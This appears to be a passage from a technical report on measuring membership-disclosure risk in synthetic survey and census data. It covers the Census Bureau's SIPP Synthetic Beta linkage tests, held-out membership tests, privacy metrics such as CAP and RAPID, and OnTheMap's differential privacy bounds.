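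The result for couples is especially odd because the closest synthetic record was the right one for about 5,060 of the 120,000 couples, but the second closest was right for only about 36. This pattern would be expected if a few percent of couples were very easy to recognize and the method hardly worked for the rest. Unscaled distance gives most weight to large dollar amounts, so the easily recognized couples may have had unusually high earnings, but the Bureau did not report who they were.

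Bureau staff did not consider this a real threat, because an outsider would not have the earnings histories and could not build the segments, and even an outsider who could would get fewer than one match in ten right. These points hold on average, but if one synthetic record were far closer to a couple than any other synthetic record, an intruder might have good reason to trust that match. Nobody tested whether this would work.

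Unlike in 2006, averaging the 16 implicates made matching worse, and the rate for couples fell from 0.54% to 0.10%. The staff suspected that averaging had moved the wrong candidates closer to the target along with the right one. But averaging is only one way to combine implicates. In Reiter's example, the attacker checked each file separately, and extra files helped him a lot.

The real values left in the 2010 file also produced some very small groups. Ten or fewer people shared each of 144 combinations of sex, link between spouses and type of Social Security benefit, for a total of 399 people. Someone who knew that a person had one of these rare combinations could look for it in the synthetic file. He would sometimes be wrong, because the Bureau had filled in missing benefit types with simulated ones, which also created rare combinations. The Bureau believed an intruder would not know anyone's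 benefit type. In the next version, it synthesized that variable too.

### Why these matches do not measure membership

In a footnote, Abowd and colleagues state that the intruder knows that the source of every synthetic record is in the Gold Standard File. This assumption was sensible for their purpose, because their intruder starts from the public survey file, where he can see every row but not the names. But it means they tested only people who were in the source, so the test has no false positive rate.

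The linking rule couldn't have detected membership because it returns a best match for every record, whether or not the person took part in the survey. Used as a membership attack, it would classify everyone as a member, so its true positive rate and false positive rate would both be 100%.

We also can't convert the match rates into an estimate of membership leakage. Suppose a segment contains 100 people of each age from 0 to 99, and the synthesizer keeps everyone's real age but draws everything else at random. An intruder who picks any synthetic record of the right age will find the true source once in 100 tries. That is 100 times better than chance, close to the 2006 result. But Sam's participation only determines whether the file has 100 sixteen-year-olds or 99, and that number would vary by about ten from one random sample to the next. Unless the intruder already knows who else took part,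 he learns almost nothing about whether Sam did. The 2006 file may have been somewhat like this, given how closely the synthetic birth dates followed the real ones.

Reiter's sampler draws every record afresh, so no synthetic record comes from a particular real record, and a linkage test has nothing to find. The file still reveals the woman's presence 63% of the time.

This matters more for recent versions of the SIPP file. Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, explain that in version 7.0 the synthesizer draws each value using only values it has already synthesized for that row. Much less of a person's real record should therefore carry over into the corresponding row. A linkage test might perform close to chance, but information about unusual people could still reach the file through the fitted models.

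### A test with held-out people

To measure membership leakage, the Bureau would have needed some people whom the synthesizer had never seen. The simplest version of the test goes like this:

1. Before fitting any model, set aside 10,000 randomly chosen respondents, together with their spouses.
2. Fit the synthesizer to everyone else and produce the implicates.
3. For each of the 10,000 held-out people, and for 10,000 people who were in the source, measure the distance to the nearest synthetic record.
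4. Choose a cutoff that only ten of the held-out people fall under, which is a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.
5. Count how many of the 10,000 members fall under it.

If about ten members do, this attack has found no leakage. If 110 do, as with the attacker in the earlier example who recognized 100 unusual people, the file exposes some of its members, and the staff can look up who they are. The staff should also try scores other than distance, because the 2006 results showed how much the result depends on the score.

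The held-out people's records have to stay out of every step. The Bureau filled in missing answers with models fitted to the whole file before synthesizing the data. If those models had used the held-out people's records, the comparison would be compromised.

A single held-out test would have taken considerable computing time in 2006, but not a prohibitive amount. According to the final report by Abowd and colleagues, filling in the missing data took about two months on two 64-processor computers, and producing all 16 implicates took another three weeks. The test would have required repeating both steps once. Testing one particular person takes much more computation, since the staff would have to fit the models many times with that person and many times without. That was not feasible at two months a run, but with a faster synthesizer the staff could do it for a few dozen of the most unusual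 people.

### How accurate the file is, and where it stands now

Low match rates matter only if the file is also useful, because random numbers would pass any linkage test. Stanley and Totty, who work at the Census Bureau, ran the same analyses on version 7.0 and on the confidential data. The typical error was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as median earnings, and 24% for regressions and similar models. Most of that gap came from a single analysis of disability insurance, and without it the error for models was 12%.

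*Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, a shorter account by Stanley and Totty, reports that the synthetic file led to the same statistical conclusion as the confidential data for 59 of 94 regression estimates. For 31 of the others, a relationship that was statistically significant in the confidential data did not show up in the synthetic data. The synthesizer mostly weakened real patterns and rarely created false ones. It did worst on changes in one person's earnings over time and on data that researchers had added from elsewhere.

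Part of the protection may simply come from lost information. Stanley and Totty acknowledge that a synthetic file could be so accurate that it reproduces real records or leaves people open to inference attacks, but in their experience files as complex as this one are not yet accurate enough for that to be the main constraint. An inaccurate file is not necessarily private either, since it can get the general patterns wrong and still contain traces of unusual people. In a distillation defense, some of these errors would matter less, because the teacher supplies the labels and the synthetic records need only provide realistic inputs.

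In *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), a National Academies expert panel judged the file's success so far to be mixed. Just over 200 people had used it. It contains about 140 variables, compared with roughly 2,900 in the ordinary public survey file. The Bureau also had to check researchers' results by hand against the confidential data.

The Census Bureau still offers version 7.0 of its synthetic SIPP data, released in December 2018, and on its *Synthetic SIPP Data* page it strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the file before the Bureau has checked them. Access resumed under a new process in July 2024, after a pause. Raab reports that such files are now confined to a secure environment, but according to the Bureau's page, last revised in July 2025, approved applicants can download the file to their own computers. The page also mentions extensive testing and a negligible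 probability of linking a record to an actual person, but gives no figures.

### A recent trial that included a membership attack

A newer project did test for membership. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation, wanted better protection for its Survey of Doctorate Recipients. *Evaluation of Noise Infusion for Large-Scale Demographic Sample Survey (SDRN)* (Task, 2025), which the agency posted in March 2026, compares several methods on the survey's existing public file. Its membership attack used nearest neighbors to guess whether a record had been in the original data, and a score of 50% means the attack did no better than guessing. Task also counted how many unique original records appeared unchanged in the protected file.

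The project first tested eight methods on 50 variables, aiming its attacks at the people most vulnerable to them, and then tested three of the methods on 250 variables. The table gives the results for the main types of method.

| Method | Attack accuracy, 50 variables | Exact copies, 50 variables | Attack accuracy, 250 variables | Exact copies, 250 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting risky cells | 83% | 93% | 73.2% | 19.1% |
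| Synthesis with decision trees | 75% | 4% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Two neural or copula-based synthesizers | 54% each | 0% | not tried | not tried |
| Differentially private synthesis | 43% to 59% | 0% | 50.2% | 0% |

The decision trees look unsafe with 50 variables and perfectly safe with 250. Task attributes the improvement to the additional trees, which add randomness. That may be right, but the attack probably also got weaker. With hundreds of columns, most records are about equally far from one another, so distance gives a nearest-neighbor attack little information. The attack still worked against cell deletion, but that method left many real values in the data. The project also switched to different software for the larger file, and the report does not make clear whether the later attack concentrated on the most vulnerable people. The 49.5% result with 250 variables is therefore weak evidence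 that decision trees are safe. The 75% result with 50 variables shows that the same type of synthesizer can leak membership.

The smaller test also shows the tension between accuracy and privacy. The decision trees reproduced the structure of the data almost perfectly. Of the two synthesizers that scored 54%, one removed most of the structure and the other added patterns that weren't in the original data. The differentially private methods ran at ε = 10, which allows a true positive rate up to about 22,000 times the false positive rate, so the failed attack on them is more reassuring than the formal bound. The range from 43% to 59% is probably mostly noise, since the attack used a pool of only 100 records.

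All these scores are averages, which can hide a few badly exposed people. Task does not report a true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

After seeing the results and consulting the agency's review board, the project recommended partial synthesis with decision trees, which differs slightly from what it had tested. The agency replaces only the facts that outsiders can easily look up, such as age, marital status and type of employer, and leaves answers about salary or job satisfaction unchanged. Task gives no attack score for this version. It could well leak more than the fully synthetic one, because someone who knows a few of a person's real answers, such as a former employer who knows their salary, could search for them in the file. According to the report, the American Community Survey already uses the same technique.

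### Attacks from outside

The National Academies panel warns that even fully synthetic data can be vulnerable to membership attacks, and that attackers often need only the released file. In an experiment it describes on synthetic health data, synthetic records that each corresponded to one real person were highly vulnerable, while records drawn afresh from a model were only slightly vulnerable. The 2006 version of the SIPP file was of the first kind, with one row for each respondent. The panel concludes that traditional synthesis may no longer protect people well enough and that formal guarantees could do better, but it names no membership attack on the SIPP Synthetic Beta itself.

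An outsider would have trouble showing that such an attack had worked. The names of survey respondents are secret, so only the agency could check the outsider's guesses about who took part. Researchers can avoid this problem by making their own synthetic files from public extracts, because they then know which records went in.

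## Whether official guidance counts membership as disclosure

Most recent guidance on synthetic data treats membership as a kind of disclosure, but none of it limits how much membership leakage a file may have. Experts disagree about whether learning that someone is in a file does any harm.

In the review for Statistics Canada, Yu calls membership disclosure "especially relevant" to synthetic data. Yu argues that synthetic data needs its own tests because most research on attacks assumes that the attacker can query the model, whereas an agency normally publishes the synthetic file and keeps the synthesizer. The practical advice is mainly about attributes and outliers. Yu recommends rounding numbers, capping extreme values and merging small categories before synthesis, and stopping decision trees from forming very small groups. These steps should also reduce membership leakage from rare values.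 The review gives Yu's views, not Statistics Canada's policy.

The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics in Britain, tells researchers that they must check synthetic data for disclosure problems before using or sharing it. Users "should consider" trying membership and attribute inference attacks, but these are optional. The Authority explains that when a synthetic record matches a real person, it is usually a coincidence, but a synthesizer that tries to reproduce a very small group may reuse a combination of values it found there. Such reuse may reveal a lot about membership, unlike a coincidental match, which reveals nothing.

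In *Methods to control disclosure risk of synthetic data*, which advises national agencies, Raab (2023) defines identity disclosure as revealing that an identified person is in the real data, which most other writers would call membership disclosure. Raab's 2024 proposals likewise start with an intruder who checks whether a person is present and then looks for facts about them. Raab therefore counts membership as disclosure, but under another name, which affects the choice of test. To control the risk, Raab suggests adjusting the synthesizer until the file passes the disclosure measures, then editing the output with traditional methods. Raab expects differential privacy to make the data too inaccurate for many uses.

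### What the expert panel recommended

The most detailed guidance is *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen privacy specialists scored a list of statements anonymously over three rounds in 2024 and agreed on ten recommendations. They thought testers should measure membership and attribute disclosure, and stop using plain similarity between real and synthetic records as a privacy measure.

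The panel's main warning about membership is that testers often describe one attack but measure a different one. They describe an attacker who learns that someone has HIV by detecting them in a dataset of people with HIV. But in the usual test, both the members and the held-out patients have HIV and the attacker knows it, so a correct guess reveals only who took part. An attacker who wanted to learn someone's HIV status would have to pick targets from the general public, where members are much rarer.

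Suppose a region has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the HIV dataset, and an attack flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out patients, it flags 50 members and 10 non-members, so 83% of the people it flags are members. If those rates hold across the region, it flags 50 members and 990 non-members, so fewer than 5% are members.

Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend the usual membership test only where an attacker would learn something new about targets from the same population as the source data. An agency that followed this literally might skip the test for an HIV dataset, where revealing membership is most harmful. It would do better to keep the test, which still shows whether individual records detectably affect the synthetic data, and add non-members from the general public.

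The panel also wants testers to compare the F1 score with the score from guessing. If half the targets are members, an attacker who ignores the file and calls everyone a member has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The proposed threshold of 0.2 makes sense only as a limit on the improvement over guessing. Pilgram and colleagues describe it that way, but Yu describes it as a limit on F1 itself. The panel was undecided about recommending the threshold.

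The panel holds that the differential privacy parameter ε does not adequately measure disclosure unless it is close to zero, so testers should attack differentially private files too. This position is sensible at ε = 10 or 20, but it is too strong for membership at ε = 1, where the guarantee itself keeps any attack weak.

Privacy regulators are less specific. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram's slides about the study, quotes regulators in Britain, Singapore and South Korea warning that synthetic data is not automatically safe. None of the quoted passages mentions membership.

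### Three measures on one small table

The most common privacy measures are simpler than an attack and don't require any non-members. The table shows six fictional people who answered a health survey, and six records from a synthesizer that can combine the survey's values in any way but cannot create new values. The order of the synthetic records has no meaning.

| Source records | Synthetic records |
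|---|---|
| Eva: 30s, North, nurse, healthy | 40s, South, surgeon, ill |
| Finn: 30s, North, clerk, healthy | 50s, North, nurse, healthy |
| Gita: 40s, South, nurse, ill | 30s, North, clerk, healthy |
| Hugo: 40s, South, clerk, healthy | 30s, South, clerk, ill |
| Iris: 50s, North, clerk, healthy | 40s, South, nurse, healthy |
| Jon: 50s, South, surgeon, ill | 30s, North, nurse, healthy |

Assume that an intruder knows everyone's age group and region, which statisticians call keys, and wants to find out who is ill.

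**Replicated uniques** are people whose keys are unique in the source and also appear exactly once in the synthetic file. Only Iris and Jon have unique keys in the source. Iris's key, "50s, North", appears once in the synthetic file and Jon's, "50s, South", never does, so only Iris is a replicated unique. The measure is 1 in 6, or 17%.

**Correct attribution probability** (CAP) measures how well the synthetic file predicts a sensitive value, called the target. For each person *j*,

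$$\text{CAP}_j = \frac{\text{synthetic records that match } j \text{ on the keys and the target}}{\text{synthetic records that match } j \text{ on the keys}}.$$

Two synthetic records share Eva's keys and both are marked healthy, so her CAP is 100%. Two share Gita's keys and one of them is marked ill, so hers is 50%. No record has Jon's keys, and the usual choices are to leave him out or to give him zero. With zero for Jon, the average is 67%. An intruder who guessed "healthy" for everyone would be just as accurate, since that guess is right for four of the six people.

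**Distance to the closest record** is, in its simplest form, the number of answers that differ between a person's record and the most similar synthetic record. Eva and Finn have exact copies in the synthetic file, so their distance is 0, and everyone else's is 1.

| Person | Replicated unique | CAP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | no | 100% | 0 |
| Finn | no | 100% | 0 |
| Gita | no | 50% | 1 |
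| Hugo | no | 50% | 1 |
| Iris | yes | 100% | 1 |
| Jon | no | 0% | 1 |

None of the three measures identifies Jon as exposed, and by CAP he is the safest person in the survey. Yet he is the only one whose presence can be proved from the synthetic file, at least by an intruder who knows that no other surgeon could have taken part. That intruder can conclude that the surgeon in the file comes from Jon's record, as with Dev in the earlier example.

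Replicated uniques depend only on the keys, which don't include Jon's job. The measure flags Iris, but this synthesizer could have produced a "50s, North" record without her. Pilgram and colleagues regard replicated uniques as at best a lower bound on identity risk. For membership, the measure can both miss disclosure and flag it where there is none.

Deleting the matching synthetic records, an option in Raab's software, can itself create a leak. If the released file lacks a combination of values that the synthesizer would normally produce often, an intruder who knows about the deletions can infer that one person in the source has that combination.

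CAP and distance fail for another reason. Suppose Kim, who never took part in the survey, is also a healthy clerk in her 30s from the North. Her CAP is 100% and her distance is zero, just like Finn's. Without comparing against people like Kim, a tester can't tell whether a good match comes from a person's own record or from what is common in the population. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) notes that critics have also said similarity measures underestimate risk.

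### Adding people the synthesizer never saw

Raab made such a comparison with the Polish survey of 5,000 people, fitting the synthesizer to 4,000 of them and keeping 1,000 as a control group. The keys were sex, age, region and size of town. For each person, Raab checked whether all the synthetic records with the same keys had the correct value for a target variable. For income, they did for 5.53% of the 4,000 people and 1.90% of the control group. For whether someone planned to work abroad, the figures were 49.28% and 31.30%.

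Raab used these figures to examine a rival method, Anonymeter, which counts an attacker's success on the control group as harmless general knowledge and any success beyond that as a privacy loss. The same figures can also be read as the results of a simple membership attack. The attacker knows a person's keys and income, looks up the keys in the synthetic file, and calls the person a member if every matching record shows the correct income. This attack has a true positive rate of 5.53% and a false positive rate of 1.90%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 74% of the people it identifies as members would be members.

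This synthetic file therefore leaked some membership information, which was detectable even with a measure designed for attribute disclosure. The false positive rate is too high to prove that any particular person took part, but an attack designed to infer membership might do better.

The results also depend heavily on the target. Most respondents had no plans to work abroad, so "no" was an easy prediction. In *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, Raab and colleagues recommend flagging such cases and, where appropriate, excluding them, because a value that almost everyone shares reveals no secret. They also found that one popular variant of CAP hardly changes when an agency releases 250 synthetic records instead of 5,000, because it counts only people for whom the file gives a definite prediction. Releasing fewer records protects people because an intruder finds fewer of them in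 the file, but this variant doesn't measure that protection.

### RAPID, a measure based on prediction

CAP relies on exact matches, so it works poorly with many keys or with finely graded numbers. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, replace the lookup with machine learning. Their attacker trains a model on the synthetic file to predict a sensitive attribute from the keys, then applies it to real people. If *g* is the probability the model gives to a person's true category, and *b* is the share of the source with that category, the person's score is

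$$r = \frac{g - b}{1 - b}.$$

A score of zero means the model does no better than someone who knows only how common the category is, and a score of one means certainty. In their example, 60% of people are healthy. A healthy person scores 0.625 if the model gives them an 85% probability of being healthy, and 0.25 if it gives them 70%. RAPID is the share of people who score above a threshold, 0.3 by default, so it counts the first person but not the second.

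Templ and colleagues tried this on 32,561 records from a well-known US census extract, with a synthetic file made by decision trees. About 72% of people scored above the threshold when the attacker tried to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. Templ and colleagues explain that education, occupation and working hours predict income well, and that any useful synthetic file will preserve this pattern.

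The 72% is therefore very weak evidence about membership. A person outside the source with the same education and job would probably get a similar score. Templ and colleagues state that RAPID and membership tests measure different things. RAPID measures how often an attacker could be confidently right, whatever the reason. Their software can also score people held out of the synthesis. A clear gap between their scores and those of the people included would be evidence of membership leakage, much like the gap in Raab's figures.

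### Synthetic census files compared with plain samples

Statistical agencies have long released random samples of real census records, usually between 1% and 10%. In *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data with Samples*, Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022) made synthetic versions of four census files and drew random samples of many sizes from the same files. They then looked for the sample size that was as useful as each synthetic file and the size that was as risky. They measured usefulness by comparing tables and regression results with those from the original data, and measured risk with a version of CAP that counts only definite predictions.

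The table gives the equivalent samples for synthpop, the decision-tree software that Raab helped develop, and CTGAN, a neural generator.

| Census file | synthpop: as useful as | synthpop: as risky as | CTGAN: as useful as | CTGAN: as risky as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1991 | 10–20% | 10–20% | 0.25–0.5% | 2–3% |
| Canada 2011 | 20–30% | 2–3% | 0.25–0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Fiji 2007 | 20–30% | 10–20% | 0.1–0.25% | 3–4% |
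| Rwanda 2012 | 20–30% | 1–2% | 0.5–1% | 0.25–0.5% |

The Rwandan synthpop file was as useful as a 20–30% sample of the records but only as risky as a 1–2% sample, which looks like an excellent trade-off. The UK synthpop file offered no such advantage. CTGAN was much less useful than synthpop in every country, and for the UK and Fiji it was also riskier than an equally useful sample. A third synthesizer, run with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, was less useful and less risky than a 0.1% sample in all four countries.

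These comparisons can't be extended to membership, because the risk measure assumes that the intruder already knows the person is in the data. Little and colleagues call detecting someone's presence "vacuous" for a census, but add that it might be a significant risk in other kinds of data. A plain 10% sample reveals the presence of one person in ten to an intruder who knows their full and distinctive record, and contains no records of the other nine. A synthetic file with the same attribute risk could expose far fewer people, or leave weaker traces of everyone in the source data.

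### Does membership matter?

The case against worrying about membership is strongest for a census. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, argues that learning someone is in a dataset is a meaningful disclosure only if that fact is sensitive and not already public. Being in the US census is neither secret nor sensitive. Snoke thinks the main danger in population data is usually that an outsider learns an attribute, and that unusual people are easier to single out because anyone unique in the data is also unique in the population. The held-out test also doesn't work for population data, because no one is left out of the data to serve as a comparison.

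Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that deniability protects people when the data are a sample of the population. An intruder who finds a matching record can't be sure it belongs to the target, because someone else in the population may share the facts the intruder knows. If the data cover everyone, that doubt disappears, but membership is then already known. They conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat in both cases, and that defenses that reduce accuracy may not be worthwhile. They acknowledge that the US standards agency NIST and Britain's data protection regulator take the threat more seriously.

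Their point about rare members is sound. They calculate an attack's precision from its true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) and the share *p* of targets who are members:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The earlier attacker recognized 100 unusual members out of 10,000 with certainty and found 110 in all, a true positive rate of 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If only one target in ten is a member, his precision is 55%, and most of the people he names could plausibly deny membership. But if he names only the 100 he is sure of, his precision is 100%. Sampling protects ordinary people, whose records resemble many others, but it may not protect the woman in Reiter's example or Jon the surgeon.

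The argument also leaves out datasets whose members all share a confidential value. Jebreel and colleagues concede that revealing membership in such a dataset, for example one from an addiction clinic, can itself violate privacy. An intruder who reliably detects a member learns that value, even if the dataset doesn't cover everyone with an addiction.

They also reviewed 13 published attacks on classifiers. If one target in ten were a member, at least 95% of the claims of membership would be correct in 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset. No attack was reliable, needed little computation, and was aimed at an accurate model that had not overfitted. The computation test is harsh, since it rules out any attack that requires training two or more extra models. Training them may be a serious obstacle when the model is huge, but hardly when it is a small one trained on a table of customers.

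The other reason to test for membership is that the tests can serve as a general check for traces of individuals, even when participation itself is harmless. If nobody can tell from a release whether Sam's record was in the source, nobody can learn anything from it about Sam that they could not have learned without his record. A low attribute score doesn't provide that assurance, as Jon's CAP of zero showed. *tidysynthesis* (2026), which presents a software package for making synthetic data, gives the ability to limit membership inferences as a reason for the growing popularity of synthesis.

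### Which case a private training set resembles

A private training set rarely covers a whole population, as a census does, and its membership is rarely public. Whether membership is sensitive depends on how the developer chose the records. If a hospital trains a model on cancer patients to predict survival, detecting that someone is in the training set reveals their diagnosis. This is close to the HIV dataset or the survey of young people in custody. At the other extreme, learning that a stock photograph of a frog was in CIFAR-10 harms nobody, though researchers use such photographs to stand in for sensitive records.

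The bank from the earlier example lies between the two. If an attacker already knows that Ana banks there, detecting her in the private set tells him that the bank labeled her record. That is harmless if the bank picked people at random, but if it labeled only customers who had fallen behind on a loan, he also learns that she fell behind. An attacker who doesn't know where she banks could find out by detecting her in either set, so the people in the reference set may need protection too.

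Deniability may also be weaker in distillation than for a published survey file. Many agencies can follow Raab's advice to keep the details of the synthesizer secret. A developer who uses generated records for distillation can keep both the generator and the records secret, but has to let people use the student. An attacker can then query the student about one person's exact record, and information may leak through the teacher's labels. Replicated uniques, CAP, distance and RAPID examine only the synthetic file, so they can't detect this leak. The developer needs to attack the student, with held-out people for both the private set and the reference set.

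## What formal analysis says about synthetic records

When an attack on a synthetic file fails, a better attack might still succeed. For some synthesizers, though, statisticians can calculate how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The US Census Bureau did this for OnTheMap, its online map of where people live and work. *Disclosure Avoidance and Analytical Validity in "On The Map"* (Andersson 2007) describes the first version, from February 2006, as the first product of any statistical agency to rely mainly on synthetic data for confidentiality.

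The data behind the map show how many people live in one census block and work in another. Blocks are the smallest census areas, and the United States has about 8 million of them. Often only one resident of a block works in a given office building, so a true count could reveal where that person lives. The Bureau draws every worker's home from a model and protects the workplace figures separately by adding noise.

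### How much one commuter can change the map

The model is a Dirichlet-multinomial, which works like drawing balls from an urn. There is one urn for each group of workers at a workplace, such as those in a certain age and pay bracket. It holds one ball for each real worker in the group, labeled with the worker's home area. The Bureau also gives every area some extra weight, called the prior, which can be a fraction of a ball. The program draws a ball at random, records its label, and returns it to the urn along with a new ball that has the same label. After *m* draws, it has *m* synthetic workers.

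Suppose Dana, an invented worker, belongs to this group. Let *a* be the weight of her home area without her, which is its prior plus the number of coworkers who live there. With her, the weight is *a* + 1. Now suppose all *m* synthetic workers come from that area. If *T* is the total weight in the urn, the probability of this is

$$\frac{(a+1)(a+2)\cdots(a+m)}{T(T+1)\cdots(T+m-1)}.$$

If Dana lives somewhere else, the denominator stays the same and the numerator becomes *a*(*a* + 1)⋯(*a* + *m* − 1). Dividing the first probability by the second cancels nearly everything and leaves

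$$\frac{m+a}{a}.$$

No other output gives a larger ratio, because the ratio is at most (*z* + *a*)/*a* if only *z* of the synthetic workers come from Dana's area. Moving one person into an area can therefore multiply the probability of an output by at most (*m* + *a*)/*a*, and ε is the natural logarithm of that number. The same limit holds if Dana drops out of the data, as long as the Bureau still draws *m* workers. In OnTheMap, *m* comes from figures that the Bureau could publish anyway.

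With 20 synthetic workers, the limit depends on *a* as follows:

| Weight *a* without Dana | Largest change in probability | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | infinite |
| 0.1 | 201 times | 5.3 |
| 1 | 21 times | 3.0 |
| 11.6 | 2.7 times | 1.0 |

In the first row, the area has no prior weight and none of Dana's coworkers live there, so a synthetic worker can come from that area only if Dana does. A single such worker therefore proves that someone in the source data lived there. Reiter's sampler has the same flaw, where one all-no record exposed the woman. With any positive prior weight, such a worker is no longer proof, but is still strong evidence if the weight is small.

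### What it took to publish the map

A prior weight of 11.6 in each of 8 million blocks would add about 93 million imaginary workers to the 20 real ones. Almost every synthetic commuter would live at a random spot in the country. *Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, 2008) was the first formal privacy analysis of synthetic data generation, and it used the commuting map as its case. The Bureau used the paper's algorithm to find the smallest sufficient prior for the third version of OnTheMap. *Formal Privacy Guarantees and Analytical Validity of OnTheMap Public-Use Data* (2008), a set of workshop slides, explains how the Bureau kept the data usable.

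The Bureau used larger home areas far from each workplace, where a few miles make little difference. It kept census tracts, which are roughly neighborhoods, for homes within the median commuting distance, merged tracts into larger areas beyond that, and used the largest areas for the most distant tenth of commutes. In the three states it tested, this left an average of 672 to 1,027 possible home areas for each workplace tract. After the program randomly selects a home area, it picks a block inside it using population counts from the 2000 census. This last step doesn't use the workers' records, so it doesn't reduce their privacy.

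The Bureau also shaped the prior to resemble real commuting, using published census tables for 2002 and the previous year's synthetic map for each later year.

Allowing a small failure probability, δ, also lowers ε, because the worst output is usually extremely unlikely. Suppose Dana's workplace has 10,000 workers and 10,000 synthetic workers, and her area has a prior weight of 10 and none of her coworkers. If all 10,000 synthetic workers came from her area, the ratio would be 1,001 and ε would be 6.9. But typically no more than about 11 do, and the probability of more than 45 is below one in a million. If the Bureau accepts a δ of one in a million, the ratio is at most 55/10 = 5.5, and ε falls to 1.7.

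Even so, a minimum prior in every remaining area produced too many strange commutes. The Bureau deleted most areas more than 500 miles away if the earlier data showed no commuters from them, along with any real workers who lived there. In other unlikely areas, it removed the prior at random, keeping it with a probability as low as 2.5%. A synthetic worker can come from an area without a prior only if a real worker lives there. An intruder can't be sure which areas still have a prior, but a synthetic worker is now stronger evidence of a real one. Accounting for this raised the guarantee's ε from a nominal 4.6 to 8.99, with a δ of one in a million.

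An ε of 8.99 is a weak guarantee, since one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 8,000. It doesn't limit the true positive rate of an attacker who may wrongly label 1 in 1,000 non-members as members. It starts to limit that rate only when the attacker must mislabel fewer than 1 in 8,000 non-members.

More releases weaken the guarantee further. Andersson mentions ten implicates of the earlier map, which researchers could use to judge how noisy a figure was. If the program starts again from the original urn for each implicate, the ε values add up, so in the example with an *a* of 0.1, ten implicates would raise the total from 5.3 to 53. Losses also add up across years for a worker who keeps the same home and job, because that worker is in the source for every year's map.

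The Bureau chose its settings by comparing the distances and directions of real and synthetic commutes. Raising the nominal ε above 4 brought little improvement overall, although groups of fewer than ten workers still gained from the increase to 4.6. Relaxing δ from one in a million to one in a thousand hardly helped. Small groups lose the most accuracy because the prior makes up a larger part of their urn, and one person is also easiest to detect in these groups.

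### An intruder who knows everyone else

The bound covers every file the synthesizer could produce. An agency may also want to know what an intruder could learn from the particular file it plans to release. Reiter, Wang and Zhang (2014), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disclosure Risks for Multiply Imputed, Synthetic Data*, consider an intruder who knows how the synthesizer works and has every confidential record except the target's. The intruder knows that the target is in the source data and wants to work out the values in the missing record.

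For each possible set of values *y*, he adds a record with those values to the ones he knows. He then calculates how probable the released files *Z* would be if the agency had started from that source. Bayes' rule combines this with what he believed beforehand:

$$\Pr[y \mid Z, \text{other records}] \propto \Pr[Z \mid \text{other records}, y] \cdot \Pr[y \mid \text{other records}].$$

Reiter and colleagues tried this on the earlier example of 1,000 people. The target was the woman who was the only person to answer no to all four questions. The agency released five implicates. The intruder began by treating all 16 combinations of answers as equally likely, so he gave the true one a probability of 6.25%.

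| Synthesizer | Probability of the true answers after the release | Is the true combination his best guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with a prior of 0.0001 per combination | 100% | yes |
| Urn with a prior of 1 per combination | 7.7% | yes, narrowly |
| Regressions without three-way interactions | 6.4% | no |
| Regressions without two-way interactions | 7.0% | no |

With almost no prior, the all-no records could only have come from the target, but with a prior of 1 they would often have appeared without the target. The regressions instead protect the target by estimating each combination partly from people who share some of the same answers. Such protection reduces accuracy. For example, a prior of 1 nearly doubles the expected number of all-no records.

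The intruder in the second row learned almost nothing, but the formal bound is large. With an *a* of 1 and 1,000 draws, the ratio can reach 1,001, so ε is 6.9 for each implicate and 34.5 for all five. *Differential privacy and statistical disclosure risk measures* (McClure and Reiter, 2012) compares the two approaches in simulations and concludes that they are "not easily reconciled", because the intruder's probabilities depend heavily on the actual values in the data, which differential privacy does not take into account.

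The two approaches agree when ε is small. Suppose the intruder is weighing two possible values for the target. The release multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of two output probabilities, which differential privacy limits to *e* to the power ε. A small ε therefore guarantees that the intruder learns little. When ε is large, the intruder may learn a little or a lot, and the calculation for the actual file helps determine which.

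This intruder wants to learn an attribute, but the same example also works as a membership test. Suppose the prior is 1 and the attacker sees a single implicate. He concludes that the woman who answered no to everything is in the source if that combination appears ten or more times. His false positive rate is about 0.1% and his true positive rate about 0.5%, so he is about five or six times as likely to accuse her when she is in the source as when she isn't. Without a prior, he detected her 63% of the time and never accused her falsely.

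Reiter and colleagues also tested a partially synthetic file of 2,562 records from a 1987 survey of young people in custody. They replaced only each person's facility and race. Before seeing the synthetic values, the intruder fitted a model to the records he knew and could guess both correctly for 14.0% of people in one group of facilities and 24.5% in the other. With five implicates, these rates rose to 14.7% and 26.2%. In the first group, he used the release to correct 37 wrong guesses but also changed 25 right guesses to wrong ones.

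The release therefore revealed little about facility and race. But the other 21 variables, on subjects such as family background, criminal history and drug use, were real. Anyone who knew enough of those facts about a particular teenager could find the matching row and learn that he had been in custody. The calculation couldn't measure this risk because it assumed he was in the data.

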